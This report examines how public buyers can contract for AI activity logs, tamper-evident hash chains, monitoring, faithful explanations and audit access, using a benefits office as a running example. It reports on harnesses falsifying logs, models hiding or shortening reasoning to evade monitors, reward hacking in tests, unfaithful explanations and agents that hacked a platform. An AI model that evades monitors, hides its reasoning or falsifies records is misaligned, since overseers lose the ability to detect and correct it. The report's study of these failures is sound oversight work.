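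In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update to the clauses "really minor" and the clauses themselves little more than a skeleton. The annexes that should state the required accuracy and the measures for transparency are blank or nearly blank. He expects that buyers without expertise will either copy in industry standards or let sellers propose the content, and that the few buyers able to write good annexes didn't need the template. The missing content is a serious problem for accuracy and transparency, but less so for audits and the handover of logs, because those terms work without an annex.

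When the Commission released the 2023 version, he also predicted that most purchases would fall under the light version. An inexperienced buyer who started from the light version might never learn that an audit clause existed.

The clauses are voluntary. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* notes that the AI Act doesn't require public buyers to use them, and a disclaimer in the text says it is not an official position of the Commission. The buyers' group behind the clauses invites public bodies to try them and send feedback, but its web page, European Commission's *Procurement of AI*, gives no figures on use. Kim and Kesari call the clauses a "proven" template, which is hard to justify without knowing who has used them or what happened.

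IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, suggests that the clauses may also influence how private companies buy AI from one another. A private hospital, for example, might demand the same logs as a ministry. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

### Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom

Canada has the strongest binding rule on access for testing. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people. If a department buys proprietary software of this kind, the government must keep the right to access and test it when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and to let third parties examine it. Departments must also document the system's decisions and give people a meaningful explanation of how and why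 a decision was made, with more detail when the stakes are higher.

Canada's directive binds departments, so a seller has to comply only if the department puts matching terms in the contract. Departments must publish an impact assessment for each system, from which outsiders can learn that the system exists but not whether the contract gives the department the right to test it. That right also depends on a specific need, so it would help a benefits office investigate a disputed decision but would be a weaker basis for routine monthly tests.

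Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses that agencies can copy into their contracts. One set requires sellers that use AI to deliver a service to disclose that use and keep records of it. Another set covers AI systems that an agency commissions, and includes terms on transparency and testing. A record that a consultant used AI to draft a report gives much less detail than a log of each step the AI took.

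The United Kingdom asks for the least. *PPN 017*, a procurement policy note for central government departments and their agencies, suggests asking bidders whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. It does not require sellers to provide activity logs, explain outputs or submit to audits.

The table compares these measures. "None known" means that no published count of contracts or users has come to light.

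| Measure | Binding or voluntary | Features required | Proof required | Known uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's March 2026 order | Directs state agencies, with no duty on sellers yet | None of the three | Seller's attestation, if adopted | None known |
| GovAI FactSheet | Voluntary unless an agency requires it | Written answers about the system | Self-declaration | 39 completed sheets by October 2025, and reported use by over 300 public bodies |
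| EU clauses, full version | Voluntary until a buyer puts them in a contract | Logs and audit, with explanation optional | Seller's own conformity assessment, which the buyer may audit | None known |
| EU clauses, light version | Same | Logs and explanation | Seller's evidence on request | None known |
| Canada's directive | Binding on federal departments | Records of decisions, explanation and access for testing | Department's published impact assessment | Published assessments, but no known count of contracts |
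| Australia's model clauses | Voluntary | Records of AI use, with transparency and testing terms for commissioned systems | Mainly the seller's disclosures and records | None known |
| UK's PPN 017 | Guidance with optional questions | None of the three | Bidder's own answers | None known |

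## Requiring activity logs and monitoring

An office that adopted any of these measures would still have to decide what its activity log should contain. The European clauses require an "appropriate" level of traceability, and GSA's clause covers only the steps a system already records. The benefits office therefore needs to list the fields itself in the specification.

### One record of a refused application

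Suppose an applicant uploads five files, including a tenancy agreement. The office refuses the application for lack of proof of address, and the applicant appeals eleven months later. An investigator could work from a record like this invented example.

| Field | Sample entry | Use to the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application A-3071 | Links all records about the applicant |
| User | Caseworker J. Ortiz, own login | Identifies whom to interview |
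| Time | 2 March 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:31 | Puts events in order |
| Exact model version | Sorting model 3.2, build 0219 | Allows a repeat test on the same model |
| System instructions | Version 12, in use since 26 February | Shows what the assistant had orders to do |
| Input | Application form and five named files | Shows what the applicant sent |
| Retrieved documents | Rules on proof of address, January edition | Shows whether the rules were current |
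| Tool calls and results | Opened files 1 to 4. File 5, tenancy agreement: "unreadable scan". Searched wage database for the applicant's full name: no match | Shows what the assistant did and what came back |
| Output | "Missing documents: no proof of address" | Shows what the caseworker read |
| Human decision | Ortiz refused the application at 09:15:40 and opened no files | Shows how far a person checked |

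The input shows that the tenancy agreement arrived. The assistant tried and failed to open it but described it as missing in its output, and Ortiz accepted that 69 seconds later. The investigator then compares versions of the system instructions, the standing directions for the model's job. Version 12 added a line telling the assistant to treat unreadable files as not supplied. A search for the same error since 26 February finds 212 other refusals, which the office can reopen without waiting for appeals.

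The log should also show who approved version 12. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes storing approvals and waivers alongside technical events. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which model version, prompts and settings were live at the time and who authorised them, but these facts are often scattered across software tools and email threads. The paper warns that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their causes. The investigator could test the suspected cause by rerunning the application under version 11, if the seller still offers the same model.

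Logs need to record the details of each tool call. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agents lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not particulars such as an email's recipient. If the benefits office's log recorded only "searched wage database", nobody could tell whether the assistant had misspelt the applicant's name.

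The investigator in this example didn't need the model's reasoning, and experts disagree about whether logs should include it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record it, including plans the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and developers' contracts may prohibit logging it.

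### How a hash chain exposes edits

The people responsible for an error may want to change the record of it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the data produces a different fingerprint. The log stores a fingerprint hᵢ with each record eᵢ, and the calculation includes the previous record's fingerprint:

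hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. The first record uses a fixed starting value. Ojewale and colleagues published a small program that builds such a chain. The program's checking routine recalculates every fingerprint and reports the first mismatch.

If a supervisor edits the record so that Ortiz appears to have opened the tenancy agreement, the record no longer matches its fingerprint. If the supervisor replaces that fingerprint too, the next record fails the check because its fingerprint depends on the old one. The caseworker acts after the assistant has finished, so a log that nobody may edit also has to store the caseworker's decision as a new record linked to the case.

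An administrator with full access could still recalculate the chain from the edited record onwards. To guard against this, the system described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what agents may do, lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to outside storage. The benefits office could send its inspector general the latest fingerprint every evening, so that only that day's records could be changed without detection.

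Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish fingerprints on a blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They think the blockchain is justified mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral custodian, but a government contract can name one. The rest of their system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so neither speed nor storage is a good reason for a seller to refuse to provide tamper-evident logs.

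### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only the log entries the software wrote. If the assistant had never recorded its failed attempt to open the tenancy agreement, every hash would still match.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that a log can be false even when its hash chain verifies. The study added a hash chain to one harness, the software that runs an agent's tool calls and usually writes its log, and made the harness falsify its own log as it worked. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others, and the chain verified in all 28.

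Records can also go missing without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A contract that requires only "tamper-evident logs" would not solve this problem.

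The remedy is a second record that the agent's software, called the harness, does not write. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the harness's actions and its exchanges with the model. They compared this ledger with the harness's own log to find missing events and false entries. Using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. However, these were coding tasks in a sandbox that the researchers controlled, and a buyer would have fewer places to put a ledger inside a seller's cloud service.

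The benefits office's existing wage database and document store can each log the requests they receive. If a search appears in the database's log but not in the assistant's, the assistant's log is incomplete. The case-management system, rather than the assistant, should record Ortiz's decision, because agents often record their own approvals. Even an independent record of Ortiz's click would not show what Ortiz understood.

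Zhao proves formally that if a log comes only from the party under audit, no reliable test can confirm that it is complete, because leaving out an event changes nothing in the remaining records. A single event that appears only in an independent record proves the log incomplete. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record, whether the buyer can obtain it, and which record the agent doesn't write.

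### What the log costs to store

If the agency has 10,000 staff who each make 40 requests a day, 250 days a year, they make 100 million requests a year. A short question and answer might take 6 KB, while an agent task that includes the text of several files and tool results might take 200 KB. The table is based on a storage price of $25 per terabyte per month and a six-year retention period.

| Type of request | Size | Added each year | Held after six years | Yearly cost by then |
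|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 6 KB | 600 GB | 3.6 TB | $1,080 |
| Agent task | 200 KB | 20 TB | 120 TB | $36,000 |

Storage that staff can search instantly costs more. At ten times the price, the agent logs would cost $360,000 a year. Scanned images would take far more space than text, so the log should link to the applicant's files rather than copy them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that links tracing how information passed between steps are the most expensive part of a log to record and search at scale.

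These costs also affect whether private customers get the log. If the assistant costs $360 per employee per year, the agency pays $3.6 million, and keeping six years of agent logs in cheap storage adds 1% to that. In the earlier three-choice example, the company built a government-only version when the running cost was 1%, and would have sold a single product to all customers only if the cost was below about 0.15%. Keeping the logs for six months would require only 10 TB and cost $3,000 a year, or 0.08%. The agency could therefore require the standard edition to include a log with short retention and an export function, and pay for long-term storage itself.

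### From a log to monitoring

A log becomes monitoring when someone looks at it in time to act, as State Department staff did during the 2023 email intrusion.

A rule for the benefits office could raise an alert whenever the assistant fails to open a file and then reports a document as missing. That would have caught the fault in version 12 on its first day. Another rule could flag refusals in which the caseworker opened no files. Each alert needs a named reviewer and a time limit, such as one working day, during which the office holds back the refusal letter. The reviewer also needs the authority to suspend the assistant if the same alert keeps occurring. IAPP notes that the real evidence of oversight is the named reviewer, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened, rather than the organisational chart that companies often point to.

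Alerts find only the faults that someone anticipated, so the office should also review a random sample. Reading 0.1% of its 100 million requests at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time staff. The chance that such a sample includes at least one of n faulty cases is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance that the review includes at least one of the 213 wrongly refused applications is only 19%, compared with 95% for a fault that affected 3,000 applications. The office would do much better to focus on refusals, where errors hurt applicants most. If it reviewed a random 5% of refusals, it would almost certainly see at least one of the 213. The reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake, which means opening the original files rather than reading the assistant's summary.

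Automated monitors can read far more than people can. OpenAI uses its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to monitor coding agents inside the company. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor examines each agent's tool use and internal reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of a session, assigns a category and severity, and sends suspicious cases to people. AINews reports that the monitor has reviewed tens of millions of runs and identified all the incidents that employees had reported. That is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal incidents that both the employees and the monitor missed. A review within 30 minutes would be soon enough for a refusal letter that goes out the next day, but too late for a payment that an assistant sends immediately.

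*Hearsay* provides a more controlled test, although its subjects were again coding agents. Three AI models from different companies read the agents' logs and correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. They were much worse at noticing that someone had altered a log. One flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones.

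Even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 5,000 needless investigations for every 100,000 clean records. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence was supported by anything beyond the agent's own words. Newer models may do better, but a careful omission may leave nothing for any reader to notice. The office should use AI monitors to look for bad decisions in the log, and mechanically compare the log with its own systems to check that nothing is missing.

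### Who keeps the log

If the seller keeps the only copy of the records, the office depends on the seller to find and hand over evidence that may embarrass the seller. Officials can delete evidence that embarrasses them if their office keeps the only copy. It is safer for the office to hold the records and an outside body to hold their fingerprints.

Some AI companies offer a no-retention option, under which they delete a customer's inputs and outputs once the model has answered. This reduces the damage if hackers break into the seller's systems. The office can still keep logs, but it has to capture each record as it is created because it can't get missing ones from the seller later. The contract should exempt from deletion any records of which model handled a request and which of the seller's staff had access, because the office may have no other source for them.

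The log is a privacy risk because it brings together people's income, addresses and perhaps medical details, and shows how quickly each caseworker works. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible, recording who reads the log, and not letting it be used for staff surveillance. An investigator still needs the details of a disputed case, so the office can't leave them out.

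Encryption offers a compromise between privacy and auditability. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents after the retention period but keeps their fingerprints and the outcome of each decision, so the hash chain can still be verified after the personal details are gone. Short entries need extra care because anyone with the fingerprint of a date of birth could find the date by trying every possibility.

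Public-records law may limit what the office can erase or withhold. US federal agencies may destroy records only under approved schedules, so the office could be breaking the law if a seller's system deletes logs automatically. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request agency records, though exemptions protect personal privacy and trade secrets, among other things. A reporter might not get an applicant's file but could reasonably ask how often caseworkers refused applications without opening a document. The office can answer such requests more easily if its log separates personal details from times, errors and outcomes.

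### The EU's logging duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act will make some of these measures compulsory for high-risk systems, including an assistant used by a European benefits office. The Act calls a system's supplier the "provider" and the organisation using it the "deployer".

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | None stated |
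| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control, and monitor the system | Six months |

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the log to cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. The Act does not list fields for a benefits assistant, so a buyer still has to specify them.

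Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduce the two retention duties. Both require logs to be kept for a period "appropriate" to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for the applicant who appealed after eleven months. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a seller retains nothing and the office never exports the log, it is unclear whether either has a duty to keep it.

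Beyond record-keeping, Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

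Two logging standards are in preparation, one international and one European. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the European standard's planned publication date, only six months before the first duties begin. A buyer who cites the European standard before it is published would be relying on an unfinished standard, as GOSIP did.

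Systems already in use before the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A European benefits office that buys an assistant now and doesn't significantly change its design could run it for more than three years before the Act requires logging. The contract could require logging sooner.

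## Requiring AI systems to explain their own steps

An activity log can show a refused applicant that the assistant failed to open the tenancy agreement, but not why the model put the application in one pile rather than another. A contract could require the seller to explain that too, but "explanation" has at least four possible meanings, and each kind of explanation proves something very different.

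### Four things a contract might call an explanation

The simplest is a record of the assistant's actions, such as the activity log.

If an AI assistant cites a rule to explain why an application was refused, such as the rule that lists acceptable proofs of address, the applicant can read the rule and judge whether it supports the refusal. But the citation does not prove that the rule influenced the assistant's answer, because a model can produce an answer first and then find a passage that fits.

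Many models also write out intermediate steps, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer. For the refused application, these might include "file 5 will not open, so I treat it as not supplied", which could help an appeal panel find the faulty instruction. The written steps would not prove what caused the refusal, since the model may use information that it never writes down.

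Users often receive a summary of the model's written reasoning instead of the full text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can leave out hesitations and corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, a model might go back and forth over whether a bank letter counts as proof of address, but the summary might mention only that the letter did not qualify. The applicant would then not see the hesitation, which they could have used in an appeal.

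A caseworker can also ask the assistant for a reason after it has answered. The assistant then writes new text, which can't have caused the earlier answer. The applicant can still contest the stated reason. If it is "no proof of address", a legible copy of the tenancy agreement rebuts it, regardless of how the model produced its answer. But the office can't rely on the stated reason to find out what went wrong.

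### The hint test

An answer from a large model involves billions of calculations, so researchers can't simply compare them with the explanation. Instead they plant an influence of their own and check whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model each question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it.
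3. Count the answers that changed to the one in the hint.
4. Among those, count the explanations that mention the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by the hint whose explanations mention it. If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and 10 of those 40 explanations mention it, the rate is 25%. The other 60 questions are excluded because the hint had no visible effect on them.

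The benefits office could run its own version with invented applicants whose documents are complete. It would add to each file a caseworker's note saying that the applicant "seems evasive". If adding the note moves an application to a slower pile and the explanation covers only the documents, the explanation is unfaithful.

A test with only 40 changed answers gives a rough estimate, so a measured rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 40%. Some answers may also change by chance, because a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). If 4 of the 100 answers move to the hinted option when the office repeats the question without the hint, the hint probably caused only about 36 of the 40 changes. The office should also check the other 60 explanations for mentions of the hint, because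 an assistant that lists everything in the file as an influence would score 100% without showing what affected its answers.

The hint test catches explanations that leave out an influence, but written reasoning can mislead in other ways. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two further tests. Researchers can alter a step of the reasoning, and if the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording may have carried hidden information. Davies and Bearman conclude that no single test covers every failure, and they found no leading developer that reports a comprehensive set.

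### What the tests have found

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, Turpin's team biased multiple-choice prompts, for example by always putting the correct option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the bias, but their explanations never mentioned it. When the bias favoured wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

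Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones that reason at length before answering had a similar problem. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

Barez and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, argue from such results that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. They also describe models correcting errors without saying so. In one example, the written steps give a triangle's longest side as 16, but a later step uses the correct value of 13. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. They still think written reasoning is useful for communication if somebody verifies it by other means.

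Young's much broader 2026 study tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, and hints changed 10,276 answers. Young used an AI model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and compared its results with those of a second method that combined keyword rules with a panel of three AI models. A separate analysis used a keyword count to compare the reasoning with the final answers.

| Model | Faithfulness rate, AI judge | Faithfulness rate, rules and panel | Reasoning contains hint keywords | Final answer contains hint keywords |
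|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% | About 87.5% | About 28.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh among the 12 models under one grader and first under another. A clause that required "80% faithful explanations" without naming the grader would let the seller pick a lenient one. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is also not good evidence of improvement since 2025, because Young used hints that were more explicit and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

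The last two columns matter most to a buyer who receives only final answers. The keyword counts are crude, but for GPT-OSS-120B nearly all the evidence of the hint was in the reasoning and none was in the answer. The models' reasoning acknowledged a hint from a supposed expert 54% of the time, compared with 79% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key. A caseworker's opinion in a file is more like the expert's hint than the stolen answer key.

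Young put the hints in the question itself, whereas the benefits assistant gets much of its information from files and databases. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of the information matters. They gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether each model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. Every model's reasoning did so less often when the evidence came from a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning also stated this decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and message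 for only seven of them. A seller's good score on hints in the user's message is therefore weak evidence that its system's reasoning would disclose the influence of a prejudicial note in a case file.

The problem persists in the newest proprietary models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on health questions in which a planted change shifted the model's answers, while its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change. Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the planted information more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Since either the reasoning or the final answer can reveal more, the office should test whichever it will receive.

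### A more favourable test

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests check only for failures, and that these failures will become rarer as models get better at ignoring hints. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

In one of their tasks, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second AI model, the predictor, then sees a patient who differs in one or two respects and predicts the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the gain is

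(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The gain from explanations is the share of errors they eliminate. Raising accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, eliminates 6 of every 20 errors, a gain of 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers.

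However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it avoided taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the four men.

These results are compatible with poor scores on hint tests, because an explanation can correctly report most of what determines a decision and still omit one improper influence. For the benefits office, the prediction test would show whether explanations are generally useful, and a hint test would check for the omission most likely to harm an applicant.

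### Written reasoning as a way to catch misbehaviour

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that a model's written reasoning can contain warning signs even when it is incomplete. Models that exploit a flaw in a test often write openly about it, with phrases such as "Let's hack". On hard tasks, language models of the usual design also have to use written text as working memory, because they can't otherwise carry a long chain of steps from one stage of the computation to the next. This makes it harder for them to complete such tasks without writing down some of the relevant reasoning, although the incriminating part could still be missing.

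In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning generally did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has also said its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if that monitoring had been running at the time.

At the benefits office, a monitor could search the AI system's reasoning for phrases such as "will not open, treat as not supplied". This would catch the faulty instruction even if the reasoning omitted other influences. But the office could not conclude that nothing was wrong just because the search found no such phrases.

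The monitor also has to interpret what it reads correctly. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three AI models computer code, another model's security analysis of that code, and the reference answer. The jury graded 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by marking every analysis "correct". Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well on the same material.

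Written reasoning appears to be becoming less useful. OpenAI reports a substantial decrease in its usefulness for GPT-6 Astra, mostly because the model writes shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve maths problems worth 30.9 minutes of work with no written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like. It did so 60.9% of the time in reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 16.1% for its predecessor. When a user asked a history question and told it to think about anything else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly.

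Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was instructed to do so, and the company found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. In one test, Astra learned that a monitor was reading its reasoning while it attacked a decoy system. It wrote out much less of its reasoning, but a monitor that also saw its actions caught every attack. The office therefore needs the activity log even if it gets the reasoning.

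### When a buyer's preferences change the reasoning

Suppose the benefits office awarded points for reasoning that never mentioned an applicant's surname. A developer could train its model to leave surnames out of its reasoning, but the model might still use them in its decisions. The office would then lose its best written evidence of discrimination.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning may reflect its decisions less faithfully if training rewards a pleasing style or penalises offensive content, because this creates pressure to make the reasoning look good. Training that rewards only correct answers creates little such pressure. The researchers worry that showing the reasoning to ordinary users would have the same effect, but they make no recommendation for or against doing so.

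A purchase condition may not have this effect. The government's share of revenue may be too small to change how a developer trains its models, and reasoning can become less informative without any such pressure. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of Astra's reasoning directly. Training can also make reasoning more useful to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that models trained specifically for this improved across several settings, and that their reasoning also became more faithful. It is unknown whether those gains would survive further training. A buyer that wants to reward good reasoning should therefore reward it for allowing accurate predictions rather than for how it looks.

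### Why providers show summaries

Developers have commercial and safety reasons to withhold raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman explain that competitors could use it to train their own models, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Keeping it from the public also reduces the pressure to make it look respectable.

But summaries may not be available when a buyer needs them. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. An office that relies on summaries to monitor its assistant could have the same problem with long cases.

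Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw reasoning to qualified third parties, including governments and accredited researchers, under agreed terms. Developers have already shared such reasoning with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A benefits office that buys through a reseller is unlikely to get the same access, but it can at least require the seller to state what kind of text it is supplying.

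### Wording a contract can defend

A clause is defensible if the purchasing office can test whether the seller has complied. GSA's clause expressly does not treat its summary of steps as a faithful explanation, so it avoids one promise that nobody can test. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Contract wording | Defensible? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "The system records every file it opens and every database query" | Yes | Compare a sample with the logs of the document store and database |
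| "Each cited passage supports the statement it accompanies" | Yes | Check 200 random citations against the original documents |
| "The seller labels each explanation as raw reasoning, a summary or a reason written afterwards, and reports any that are missing" | Yes | Count blank and unlabelled explanations, and ask for the developer's documentation of how it produces them |
| "A planted note changes the output without a mention in the explanation in at most 2% of test cases" | Yes, with a named grader | Run the hint test on invented applications |
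| "Explanations eliminate at least 20% of a predictor's errors on similar cases" | Yes, with named predictors | Run the prediction test on invented applications |
| "The system faithfully explains its reasoning" | No | A hint test can disprove this, but no test can prove it |
| "The system discloses all of its reasoning" | No | Turn off written reasoning where possible. If the system still sorts difficult cases correctly, it can reason without writing |
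| "The reasoning contains no biased content" | No | Change only the surname. If the output changes and the reasoning still looks clean, the seller has met the clause and the bias remains |

The clause on planted notes does not set a minimum faithfulness rate, because that could favour the less safe product. Gema and colleagues use a better measure, which multiplies the share of answers that follow the cue by the share of those answers whose explanations don't mention it. In the earlier example, the hint changed 40% of answers and 75% of those explanations didn't mention it, so the unmentioned influence was 30%. If a note sways another assistant in only 4% of cases but its explanations never mention the note, its faithfulness rate is zero, yet it would be much safer for applicants because its unmentioned influence is only 4%.

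The office could also require AI systems to produce readable reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that a capable language model can use to score how legible the reasoning is. Legible reasoning can still be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect how the system reached its answer.

With 1,000 invented applications, a measured rate of 2% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. The office should repeat the tests whenever the seller changes the model. It should also write the planted notes itself and keep them secret from the seller.

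## Requiring access for testing and audit

The benefits office can test the assistant's explanations only if the seller lets it submit invented applications. An audit hook provides this access. Audit findings depend on how much access auditors have. Some can only send questions to a finished product, while others work on site at the developer's office.

### Four levels of access

| Access | At the benefits office | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
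|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the deployed system | Submit invented applications | Wrong or biased outputs on the cases tried | Failures on other cases, and the cause of any failure |
| Settings and logs | Read the system instructions, filters and activity log | Which part failed and when someone changed it | Why the model itself responded as it did |
| Internal workings or weights | Analyse the signals inside the model, or train it further | Information or abilities that ordinary outputs don't show | How the company trains, supervises and uses the model |
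| Staff and documents | Interview engineers and read internal test reports | Known faults and shortcuts taken in development | Anything that nobody wrote down or will discuss |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors can't test an AI system rigorously through queries alone. The system accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. If an output is wrong, they can't tell whether the model or a filter around it was responsible. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased.

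Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. Access to the model's internal signals would let the auditor train a classifier, a small program, to predict each user's politics from those signals. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, though the classifier may just be a poor one. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect. The benefits office might want the same evidence about applicants' ethnicity.

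Three of the paper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries, treating them as the minimum for an informative audit because they provide concrete evidence about the particular system, work on any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It does not settle when an auditor needs more.

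For the benefits office, access to settings and logs would probably give the most useful information for the least effort. In the earlier example, the fault was a line in the system instructions, which anyone could have read without inspecting the model's internals. Access to the weights would be more useful to a specialist investigating a pattern of discrimination that the office could measure but not explain.

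### Security and trade secrets

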